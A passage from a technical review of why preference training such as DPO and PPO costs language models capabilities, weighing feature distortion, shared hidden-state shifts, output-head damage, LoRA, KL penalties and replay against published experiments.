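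One set of results on the question-answering task looks more like the image experiments. Four ORPO runs used the engineering preferences, each with a different SFT stage or none. Compared with the base Llama model, their win rates changed by −0.9 to +4.2 points on engineering questions, but all four dropped on cooking questions, by 1.7 to 10 points. The DPO runs showed no consistent drop on cooking questions, and most of the other changes on those questions were small.

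These gaps between domains could arise because fine-tuning moves some features more than others, or because the model has learned what people like in a Reddit summary and writes news summaries the same way.

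## How much of the loss distortion explains

Feature distortion could cause part of the capability loss in preference training, but no experiment described so far has tied a particular loss to it, and several losses have better-supported explanations. The distortion account makes four predictions:

- Losses grow with distance from the preference data.
- The features of familiar inputs move differently from those of unfamiliar ones.
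- Restoring the features, or refitting the head to them, restores the skill.
- A better prompt alone does not restore it.

Rival accounts share some of these predictions, so a result can agree with distortion without supporting it over the alternatives.

### Distance from the preference data

The evidence on distance is mixed. Thede and colleagues found that some models' multilingual scores fell after DPO on legal data, which fits the prediction if the training data were mostly in English. But the Gemma models' multilingual scores barely changed under the same training.

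Thede and colleagues also replaced the legal data with the same amount of general instruction and preference data. General data should be closer to general benchmarks, so the distortion account predicts less forgetting. Instead, forgetting in mathematics and reasoning rose slightly, although the models handled rephrased questions better. The test is weak because it averages over SFT and DPO, and the legal mixture already contained some general data. Kim and colleagues' result also counts against the distortion account, because word overlap between preference pairs and benchmarks did not predict forgetting. But word overlap is a crude measure, and neither group measured distance in the model's own features.

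The accuracy losses on the three tasks Yuan tested do not follow the predicted order either. Of the 549 preference pairs, 171 were about tool use and none were about extraction, yet tool use lost more accuracy than extraction. Routing, which was furthest from the pairs in both topic and format, lost the most, as predicted.

Yuan's setup also rules out the simplest form of distortion, in which the output head changes while the features of unfamiliar inputs stay fixed. Yuan trained only attention matrices and froze the output head, so an input's output could change only if its final features changed. Routing must therefore have lost 30 points because its own features changed. Distortion could still happen inside the network, where later trained layers act as a head for earlier ones. The same reasoning applies to any LoRA run that freezes the output head.

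### Shared and uneven movement

For an input *x*, the change in the final hidden state has two parts:

$$\Delta h(x) = \delta + r(x)$$

Here *δ* is the average change over all inputs and *r(x)* is the part specific to *x*. Distortion concerns *r(x)*. If *r(x)* were zero everywhere, every hidden state would move by the same vector, and subtracting a fixed constant for each token from that token's score would repair the output exactly.

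In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) measured both parts in preference training. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to a driving situation by how serious the physical consequences would be, using the average log-probability per token as the score. On 600 unseen lists, the model put the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when it generated text, almost every sample repeated the meaningless token "textt". Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed into repeating one token or the forms of one word.

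In these models, the representations of different responses mostly shifted in the same direction. Across 900 rejected responses, the shift for a typical response had a cosine above 0.97 with the average shift in each of six runs. Chosen and rejected responses also shifted together. A ranking loss depends only on differences between scores, so a shift that changes both scores by similar amounts barely affects it. In four collapsed models, the shift lowered the scores of both responses by 15 to 65 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability) but changed the margin between them by less than 3.

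Li and colleagues then tested whether the shift causes the collapse. Adding the shift to a base model made it repeat the same token, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the token scores reduced the share of degenerate answers on 60 held-out prompts from 100% to 0%. The same correction worked for every prompt, whereas distortion would require different corrections for different inputs.

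These measurements used responses from the preference datasets, so they don't show whether representations of other text, such as arithmetic problems, would shift by the same vector. The collapse is also unusual. The table shows Llama-2-7B after training on UltraFeedback pairs. The dose is how much the shift raises one token's score, divided by how far that score was below the top token's score in the base model. When the dose is above 1, the token overtakes the base model's top token.

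| Training | Length of the shift | Dose | Repetitive or nearly empty samples | Samples preferred to the base model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 84 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO | 114 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights, three times as long | 85 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 14 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, three times as long | 44 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how large the margin gets before each loss stops increasing it. Their per-token loss increases the margin to about 42 nats per token, compared with about 2.4 for SimPO and about 0.3 for DPO. DPO's figure is low because it sums the log-probabilities of a whole response, so its margin can be spread over hundreds of tokens. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse, so DPO's reference model does not explain why DPO avoids it.

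The shorter SimPO run failed differently, with its samples turning into strings of unrelated words. Adding the shared shift to the base model did not reproduce this failure. Uneven movement is one possible cause. Studies of other preference-trained models have found that some features rotate relative to others, but they did not compare inputs at different distances from the training data.

### Bringing a skill back

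If a small repair brings a skill back, the skill was not erased. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

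They then briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the people it had learned about earlier and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and it still reached 96% when they started the retraining at the end of the second training stage. The retraining could not have taught the model the test answers, because the two halves were about different people. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and think the model had lost the ability to apply its knowledge to the task.

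Something similar happened with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten examples that changed the assistant's identity lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals raised the score back to about 99%. The model had already been through preference training, but supervised fine-tuning caused the drop.

Retraining could produce the same recovery even if the features were distorted, because it can adjust the features and the head together. A prompt is a better test because it doesn't change the weights. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2023 that a fine-tuned model may misidentify the task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) summarizes their view as being that the model selects the wrong mode from a mixture of possible ones, and that a carefully chosen prompt can recover the lost ability.

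If a prompt restores a skill, the model was probably performing the wrong task before. This doesn't rule out distortion, because a new prompt also changes the hidden states and might move them to where the head still works. Harmon and colleagues found that the choice of prompt strongly affects how much forgetting a test measures, but they studied whole training pipelines. Few researchers, if any, have tried to recover capabilities lost specifically in preference training by prompting alone.

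### Facts that disappear and return

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how new training can hide facts that a model still stores. They fine-tuned a model on new facts that shared no answers with one group of old facts. Recall of those old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined.

Their simplified model represents fact *i* by a key *kᵢ = √α μ + √(1−α) eᵢ*. The unit vector *μ* is common to all facts, *eᵢ* is a random unit vector specific to one fact, and *α* sets how much the keys have in common. A first layer turns keys into features. During training on *n* new facts, the features of an old fact *a* change at the rate

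$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b\cdot k_a)\,g_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar g$$

where *g_b* is the gradient of new fact *b*'s loss with respect to its features, and *ḡ* is the average of these gradients. The approximation holds because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the overlap between any two keys is about *α*.

Kumar and colleagues' theorem relies on inputs with no overlap with the training data. When every input overlaps with the training data by about the same amount, all the features move together instead. Language models may be closer to the second case, since nearly all the dot products that Razin and colleagues measured between hidden states were positive.

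The shared movement makes the new answers more likely for every question, so they displace the old ones. Much of this movement later reverses because of normalization, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, a large shared component leaves too little of that length for the components that distinguish the facts, so training shrinks the shared component again.

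In a Transformer trained on invented biographies, subtracting the shared change from the token scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which comes from changes specific to each fact. These changes are uneven, as in distortion, but they pull each old fact toward the answers of the new facts it most resembles. Distortion, by contrast, should mainly harm inputs unlike the training data.

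The collapse mainly affected old facts whose answers were unlike the new ones, even though the features had moved almost evenly. So a loss that grows with distance from the training data does not by itself show distortion.

Palit and colleagues found the same kind of collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Recall recovered without intervention when the new facts were arbitrary, but not when they concerned real products and their manufacturers. They argue that the kind of product remains useful for predicting the manufacturer, so training does not undo the shared shift. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A consistent preference for one style might also sustain a shared shift, but these experiments did not use preference training.

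### Damage in the output head

Another possibility is that the features stay usable and the head goes wrong. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, located much of the forgetting in the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in the new data. An output embedding is the part of the head that scores one token. With hidden state *h*, the gradient for token *t*'s embedding *w_t* is

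$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h$$

where *p_t* is the token's predicted probability, *y* is the actual next token, and the bracket is 1 if *t* is *y* and 0 otherwise. If a token never appears as the next token, every step pushes its score down. Each push is tiny, but the Adam optimizer rescales small, consistent gradients into nearly full-sized steps.

Han and colleagues continued pretraining several English-capable models on Korean text. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% in five models, without slowing the learning of Korean. Freezing the corresponding input weights had almost no effect. Forgetting was also worse when more of the old vocabulary was missing from the new data. In Pythia-410M, the loss on old text rose by 0.04 nats after training on mathematics, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean.

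The account explains less of the forgetting when the new data use familiar words. After instruction tuning on English examples, freezing the whole output head prevented less than 3% of the forgetting in two Pythia models, while freezing the feed-forward layers prevented 28% and 40%. Repairs also had to happen during training. Editing the damaged embeddings afterward reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, because other changes in the head had compensated for the drift.

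These experiments used continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. DPO should do less of this damage because its chosen response lowers an absent token's score while its rejected response raises it, so the two effects at least partly cancel. LoRA runs with a frozen head avoid the damage completely, so this damage cannot explain Yuan's routing loss. It could contribute to multilingual losses when developers train all the weights on English preferences, and freezing the head during DPO would test that.

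### Changes in format and style

A model can also score worse because it answers in a different way. Thede and colleagues found that SFT on legal data reduced their measure of verbosity by 39% in the Gemma models and 36% in the Llama models, while DPO reduced it by at most 7%. Such changes can reduce accuracy even if the model loses no knowledge. After SFT, some models also reasoned in fewer and less coherent steps, and a model that stops writing out its calculations may get more of them wrong.

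Yuan's results show how much the output format matters. DPO lowered the average log-probability per token of the correct answers by 0.15 nats for extraction, 1.04 for tool use and 1.47 for routing. The fall for tool use was about 70% as large as the fall for routing, but the loss in accuracy was only about 12% as large. Yuan suggests that the fixed fields of a tool call, which a routing label lacks, guide the model toward the correct answer. Of the 45 tool-use errors that training introduced across eight runs, 35 were wrong company codes, which the model has to fill in freely.

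The invented routing labels had the right style, so the model seems to have identified the task as labeling. By the end of training, however, most routing errors were valid labels that didn't fit the request, which a change in format alone cannot explain.

In Kim and colleagues' DPO experiment with Llama, scores on mathematics and instruction following fell much further than scores on the two multiple-choice tests. A change in how the model writes, displaced probability, or damaged features would each do more harm on tests that require written answers, so the scores alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

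### When goals overlap

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes that preference training can cost capability even if it moves every hidden state by the same vector. The theory assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the hidden state at a given layer. Let *v* be the safety direction and *c* the direction in which a capability improves fastest, both of length 1, with an angle *α* between them. If training shifts the hidden state by *δ*, the changes in safety and capability are

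$$\Delta_S = v\cdot\delta,\qquad \Delta_C = c\cdot\delta,\qquad \|\delta\|\le B$$

The limit *B* stands for the KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point. Young defines the alignment tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability subspace, the space spanned by all the capability directions. For one capability, the rate is *cos²α*, which is 0.25 at 60° and zero at 90°. The greatest possible gain in safety for a given change in capability is

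$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

The table gives two points on this curve for several angles, with *B* = 1.

| Angle | Tax rate | Capability change at the greatest safety gain | Greatest safety gain with capability unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

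The tax rate is a flawed measure of loss because squaring *cos α* removes its sign. The rate is 0.25 both at 60°, where making the model safer also makes it more capable, and at 120°, where it makes the model less capable. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a capability loss, but by the theory's own definitions this is true only at 180°. The rate measures how much safety one has to give up to keep capability exactly constant, so predicting a loss also requires the sign of *cos α*.

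Young replaces each input's shift with the average shift, *δ*, which leaves out the input-specific part, *r(x)*, where distortion occurs. Refitting the head could repair distortion, but Young's tradeoff would remain as long as the two goals required opposite changes in the same features.

The linear approximation also holds only for small shifts. After a large shift, the directions may change, and a capability may no longer rise or fall at a constant rate.

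Young's paper includes no experiments, but its theory predicts that larger models should lose less. Capabilities with no inherent link to safety should overlap with it only by chance, which gives a tax rate of about *m/d* for *m* such capabilities and a hidden state of *d* numbers. With 40 capabilities and 4,096 numbers, the rate is about 0.01. Larger hidden states lower this rate, except where the overlap is inherent, as it may be between persuasive and manipulative writing. Harmon and colleagues found a different effect of size from Thede and colleagues, and neither group measured the angles.

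Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, provide some indirect evidence. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful responses and kept only the part of each update along those directions. The mathematics training was more useful, and the harmful training more harmful, than when they kept only the part along random directions.

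When the training data mixed the two, removing the alignment directions hurt mathematics more than removing random directions, without reducing harmfulness any faster. So alignment and general learning seem to overlap heavily in the weights. This makes a tax rate of zero less plausible but doesn't test the formula, because the formula concerns angles between directions in the hidden states.

A direct test would estimate the angle for each capability before preference training, then check whether the angles predict the later gains and losses. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) estimates a capability subspace in the weights, using gradients on small datasets for skills such as reasoning and coding. A similar calculation on hidden states could give the angles.

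### How well distortion fits each loss

Distortion probably explains a small part of the loss in ordinary DPO, and the evidence is too indirect to put a number on it.

| Loss | How well distortion accounts for it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models' errors on unfamiliar comparisons | Plausibly, in part | The new head meets the theory's conditions, but overfitting explains many of the same results |
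| Lower scores in other languages after DPO | Possibly | The loss fits the prediction about distance, but so would damage to rarely used output embeddings |
| Lower scores on cooking questions after ORPO on engineering questions | Possibly | The pattern resembles the image experiments, but the losses are small and DPO shows no consistent drop |
| Worse mathematics and instruction following after DPO | Unclear | Displaced probability, changes in style and overlapping goals could all have the same effect |
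| Forgotten facts | Weakly | DPO causes little of this loss, and in other fine-tuning a shared shift hides facts that the model still stores |
| Invented labels and unexpected formats | Poorly | Yuan attributes the invented labels to interference from the preference data's financial vocabulary |
| Endless repetition of one token | Not at all | A single shared shift reproduces the collapse, and subtracting it stops the repetition |

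Mathematics and instruction following matter most here because their scores fell the most in Kim and colleagues' DPO experiment. Three tests on a model with these drops would narrow down the cause. If worked examples in the prompt restored the scores, the model had probably misjudged the task or changed its style. If subtracting one average shift from all the hidden states restored them, the hidden states had mostly shifted together. Distortion would be the leading explanation only if both of these tests failed to restore the scores and refitting the head on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar problems succeeded.

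## Freezing the network or limiting updates to low rank

Freezing the network's weights prevents feature distortion because the features are computed from those weights. Developers can still train a probe on the frozen features to predict which responses people prefer. But the probe only scores text, so developers have to use its scores during generation to change what the model writes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does change the network, but limits the weight updates to low rank. It often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, although some of this advantage disappears when researchers choose the learning rate for full fine-tuning with forgetting in mind.

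### Scoring responses from a frozen model

The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-N sampling. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it as generating *N* independent responses and picking the one that a reward model scores highest. Each extra response requires another generation and improves the expected result less than the one before. On average, the best of *N* responses outscores a share *N*/(*N* + 1) of the responses the model might have written, which is 50% for one response, 80% for four and 94% for 16.

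Reranking also can't supply a response that the model hardly ever writes. If one response in a thousand is good, 16 samples will include a good one only 1.6% of the time.

The scorer can require very little computation. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scored responses with linear layers on a language model's hidden states. This scorer had less than 0.005% as many parameters as ordinary reward models and outperformed them. The model already computes hidden states when it writes a response, so most of the computation goes into generating the extra responses.

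A bigger problem is that frozen reward models were usually less accurate than trainable ones when preference data were plentiful. Sampling more responses also gives the reward model more chances to pick a bad one. In an experiment with a small Gemma model and movie reviews, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) found that best-of-N became less reliable on hard prompts as *N* grew.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes two alternatives to reranking finished responses. Guided decoding uses a scorer to adjust token probabilities during generation, which requires extra computation. Other methods edit the hidden states. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), for example, trains a value function to predict reward from hidden states and uses it to guide the edits. The weights stay frozen, so switching off the edits restores the original model exactly. But the edits change the features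 while they are on, so the frozen head may no longer suit them.

### How LoRA restricts an update

LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix *W₀* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and *α* is a constant that scales the update. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, *B* and *A* have 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. *B* usually starts at zero and *A* at random values, so training begins from the unchanged pretrained model.

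For an input *x*, the layer's output changes by (*α*/*r*)*BAx*. At rank 16, this change is always a linear combination of the 16 columns of *B*, and it is zero for any input orthogonal to the rows of *A*. The rank does not limit the size of the change, since multiplying *B* by 1,000 makes the change 1,000 times as large without raising the rank. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that the size of the update depends mainly on *α*, not on *r*.

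Limiting updates to low rank doesn't make features move evenly either. Suppose LoRA trains the first layer of the two-layer linear network on a single input *x*, and *u* is an orthogonal input of the same length. Full fine-tuning would leave the features of *u* fixed, but LoRA moves them somewhat because the random matrix *A* maps *x* and *u* to vectors that are only roughly orthogonal. Early in training at rank 16, the features of *u* typically move about a quarter as far as those of *x*, and they are as likely to move in the opposite direction as in the same one. Because this movement is uneven, LoRA can still distort features in the setting of the original theory.

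### Learning less and forgetting less

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, the standard early comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of commonsense and science questions. After 20 billion tokens of mostly Python code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 and the LoRA model 0.617. The LoRA model had also learned less, solving 22.4% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 26.3% for the fully fine-tuned model, which had already reached 21.8% after 4 billion tokens.

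(That LoRA model had a rank of 256, so it trained 16 times as many weights as a rank-16 version would.)

A model that changes less will forget less, so the useful comparison is between models that have learned the same amount. The results of that comparison depended on the subject. When Biderman and colleagues trained on programming questions and answers, rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning's best HumanEval score of about 50% and forgot less. On mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had the slightly better tradeoff. On a broad mixture of conversations and other tasks, which is closer to the data developers use to train assistants, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality and forgot less after six passes over the data.

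### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa-base with each method on six classification tasks. They then measured how much worse the model had become at predicting missing words in text like its pretraining data. At equal task accuracy, LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning on all six tasks.

They then looked at how the weights had changed, using the singular value decomposition. This writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts,

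$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

where each part responds to one input direction, *vᵢ*, and produces one output direction, *uᵢ*. The singular value *σᵢ* is its strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest pretrained directions. LoRA added strong new directions that resembled none of the old ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these "intruder dimensions" and define them as singular vectors whose cosine similarity with every pretrained singular vector is below a chosen threshold. In Llama-2-7B, they appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 model trained on mathematics had none.

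Models with more intruder dimensions had forgotten more. Across RoBERTa runs at different learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and forgetting was 0.971, while in Llama-2-7B it was 0.59. Models trained with LoRA at high learning rates had many intruder dimensions and forgot more than fully fine-tuned models did. The correlation alone doesn't show that intruder dimensions cause forgetting, because a higher learning rate increases both.

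To test the cause, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder dimension in each weight matrix of a trained model and multiplied its singular value by a factor *λ* between 0 and 1:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_0+\Delta W+(\lambda-1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Here *ΔW* is the whole LoRA update, so *λ* = 1 changes nothing and *λ* = 0 removes the intruder dimension. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, setting *λ* to 0.3 eliminated a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model that had learned to recognize duplicate questions, *λ* = 0.7 eliminated a third of the forgetting without lowering accuracy. Shrinking a pretrained direction of similar strength made forgetting worse.

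This shows that intruder dimensions do harm and that the new task hardly needs them at full strength. But the control is weak, because pretrained directions carry pretrained knowledge, so weakening them should do damage. A stricter control would shrink the whole LoRA update by a comparable amount. If that reduced forgetting just as much with the same loss of accuracy, intruder dimensions would not be a special cause of forgetting.

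LoRA also lost its advantage when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each update into the weights before starting the next task. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning. The researchers retrained the classification head for each task before testing, so a mismatch between the features and an old head can't explain the losses. The features had become less useful to a linear head, which is worse than distortion that retraining the head can repair.

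A later experiment on BERT, a similar model, had the opposite result. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning after a sequence of tasks. However, the LoRA model's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%, because it had learned less to begin with.

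### Tuning the learning rate

Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning are very sensitive to the learning rate. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that LoRA learns best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both puts one at a disadvantage. But using the rate at which each method learns best can also be unfair, since a somewhat lower rate may greatly reduce forgetting with little loss of learning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that small models fine-tuned on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data kept more of their original capabilities at lower rates.

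Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared checkpoints from many learning rates and points in training. In GPT-2, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much, but only when fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for learning, they reproduced an earlier result that favored LoRA.

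They confirmed the advantage of full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, but they used the same mathematics questions on which Biderman and colleagues had already found it slightly better. They tested code only on GPT-2, so it is unknown whether a lower learning rate would also erase LoRA's larger advantage in code on Llama-2-7B.

Other supervised experiments disagree about how much LoRA helps:

- *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a large advantage in image classifiers. After training on satellite images, LoRA reached 95.2% accuracy and kept 86.4% of the model's original accuracy on everyday objects. Full fine-tuning reached 97.2% but kept only 41.2%, and even at the lowest learning rate tested it kept just 55%.
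- *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found almost no difference when it taught Qwen2.5-1.5B new answers. Both methods learned the same number of answers on the knowledge test MMLU, and LoRA forgot 20.1% of the old ones against 21.4% for full fine-tuning. On a medical test, LoRA forgot slightly more.
- *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found similar forgetting with both methods. It suggests that LoRA helps mainly when the new task is far from what the model can already do, as code is.
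- *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found that LoRA both learned less and forgot more, with the largest gap in instruction following. It points to intruder dimensions as a possible reason.

The suggestion about distance fits the satellite image and code results, but not the Brazilian medical training, which was also quite specialized. It would agree with the distortion theory, which holds that full fine-tuning does the most harm on unfamiliar data. But none of these experiments varied the distance while holding the method and the amount learned constant.

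### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, LoRA seems to learn about as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Such a small update is enough because rewards contain little information. With 10,000 problems, 32 responses to each and one bit per response, training supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 update has about 3 million parameters.

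A preference label is also a single bit. But DPO often trains on responses that other models wrote, and their text contains information that the policy's own responses would not. The argument therefore applies better to PPO and GRPO than to DPO.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, got less favorable results for LoRA on similar problems. Average accuracy rose from 40.5% to 44.9% with full fine-tuning but only to 42.5% with LoRA. They used one learning rate for every method, which may have held LoRA back. A gap this small may also be noise. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), LoRA scored 78.1% and full fine-tuning 77.3% on a hard mathematics test, but repeating full fine-tuning with other random seeds changed its score by several points.

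These results are about learning, but models that reach the same reward can lose different amounts of other skills. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) measured such a loss in Qwen3-14B after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model was tested on competition problems from AIME and wrote out its reasoning before answering. Full fine-tuning cut its score from 0.458 to 0.222, while a LoRA run left it at 0.467.

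Verma suggests that full fine-tuning damaged the embedding and output layers, which LoRA left frozen. Freezing only those layers during full fine-tuning would test this. The comparison is not well controlled, because the full run lasted 200 steps and the LoRA run 100, and the two used different numerical precision. Verma also did not match the rewards the two runs reached, so the LoRA model may have kept its skill simply because it trained less.

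### Preference training at a matched win rate

The closest comparison for preference training is an older paper, *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023). Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B using PPO with rank-8 LoRA and compared the result with a fully fine-tuned model that another team had released. Both started from the same SFT model and used the same reward model. Language models judged how often each model's responses beat those of an older OpenAI model. To measure factual accuracy, they had the models write short biographies and checked what share of the individual claims was correct.

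| Model | Win rate (%) | Correct claims (%) | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 37.0 | 39.7 | 121 |
| PPO, all weights | 46.7 | 34.5 | 248 |
| PPO with LoRA | 47.5 | 39.4 | 171 |
| PPO with LoRA, no KL penalty | 48.2 | 38.4 | 218 |

Full fine-tuning reduced factual accuracy by about five points, while LoRA reached nearly the same win rate with almost no loss. The fully fine-tuned model also wrote longer biographies, which leave more room for doubtful claims. Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the LoRA model without a KL penalty wrote almost as much and lost only 1.3 points.

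A more serious weakness is that the two models may differ in other training settings, because Sun and colleagues didn't have the hardware to run full fine-tuning themselves and used a released model instead. They ran LoRA for 100 steps, while the released model had trained for the equivalent of 40. A single released model also can't show how much full fine-tuning varies from run to run, or whether a lower learning rate would have preserved its accuracy.

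The same experiments show that LoRA alone doesn't keep a policy close to its starting point. Without the penalty, the KL divergence from the SFT model after 180 steps was about six times as large as with the standard penalty. Sun and colleagues suspect that LoRA still restrains training, since the win rate stayed high, but they didn't compare it with full fine-tuning without the penalty.

LoRA thus kept its advantage at a matched win rate in one imperfect comparison using PPO. No such comparison seems to have been published for DPO. A fair one would try several learning rates for both methods, save checkpoints throughout training, and compare capabilities between checkpoints with equal win rates. DPO can still cause harm when used with LoRA. Yuan measured a 30-point loss on one task after training only 0.034% of the weights, and Sinha and colleagues found rotated features in models they had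 trained with DPO and LoRA.

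## Penalties, projections and on-policy training

LoRA limits the rank of an update, but not the update's effect on the skills a developer wants to keep. Other methods target those skills more directly. Penalties discourage changes to the weights, to the outputs or to performance on old data, while gradient projection removes the part of each update that conflicts with chosen capabilities. On-policy training often causes less forgetting than training on stored responses, even without a penalty or projection.

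### What each penalty holds fixed

An L2 penalty adds *λ‖θ − θ₀‖²* to the loss, where *θ₀* stands for the starting weights and *λ* sets the strength. It penalizes a change of a given size equally for every weight. A KL penalty penalizes changes in the output probabilities on the training prompts, however far the weights move. Replay keeps training the model on old data, so the loss rises if the model gets worse on that data.

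The two-layer network with one feature shows how these differ. Its weights start at *v = b₁ = b₂ = 1*, so it correctly outputs *x₁ + x₂*. Suppose the new training data contain only the input (1, 0), and (0, 1) represents an old skill.

| New weights (*v*, *b₁*, *b₂*) | Squared distance from the start | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.25, 0.8, 1) | 0.10 | 1 | 1.25 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

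The change in the upper row damages the old skill and the change in the lower row is harmless, but an L2 penalty is about 15 times larger for the harmless one. A penalty on the output at (1, 0) is zero in both cases, so it can't prevent the damage. Only a term that includes (0, 1) could prevent it.

The KL penalty in RLHF has the same limitation. For a small weight change *Δθ*, the divergence on a set of prompts *D* is approximately

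$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F_D\,\Delta\theta$$

where the Fisher information matrix *F_D* records how strongly each direction in the weights affects the output probabilities on those prompts. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove that if a model starts out optimal for a skill, its loss of that skill equals the KL divergence on the skill's own prompts. A weight change that hardly affects the answers to preference prompts may still have a large effect on mathematics problems, and the penalty would not register it. The penalty can help indirectly, though, when the same weight changes affect both.

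### Replay and PPO-ptx

Ouyang and colleagues added replay to PPO when they trained InstructGPT. Their method, PPO-ptx, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The left term is the usual reward with a KL penalty. In the right term, *z* is a passage of pretraining text and *γ* sets the term's weight, so *γ* = 0 gives ordinary PPO. Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising the KL coefficient *β*. This lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, whereas a suitable *γ* restored them with little loss of reward. A KL penalty that acts on the wrong prompts would explain this result.

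Replay can also cancel the new training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* mixed 10,000 general preference pairs into 10,000 safety pairs when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Instruction following was 67.3% before training, 41.2% after DPO on safety pairs alone, and 64.5% after DPO on the mixture. But the model's score for resisting jailbreaks, which safety pairs alone had raised from 56.6% to 97.7%, was only 57.3% with the mixture. The general pairs favored helpful answers, which may have worked against the refusals in the safety pairs. Plain pretraining text might interfere less. Replay also lengthened training in an SFT experiment, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes.

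### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

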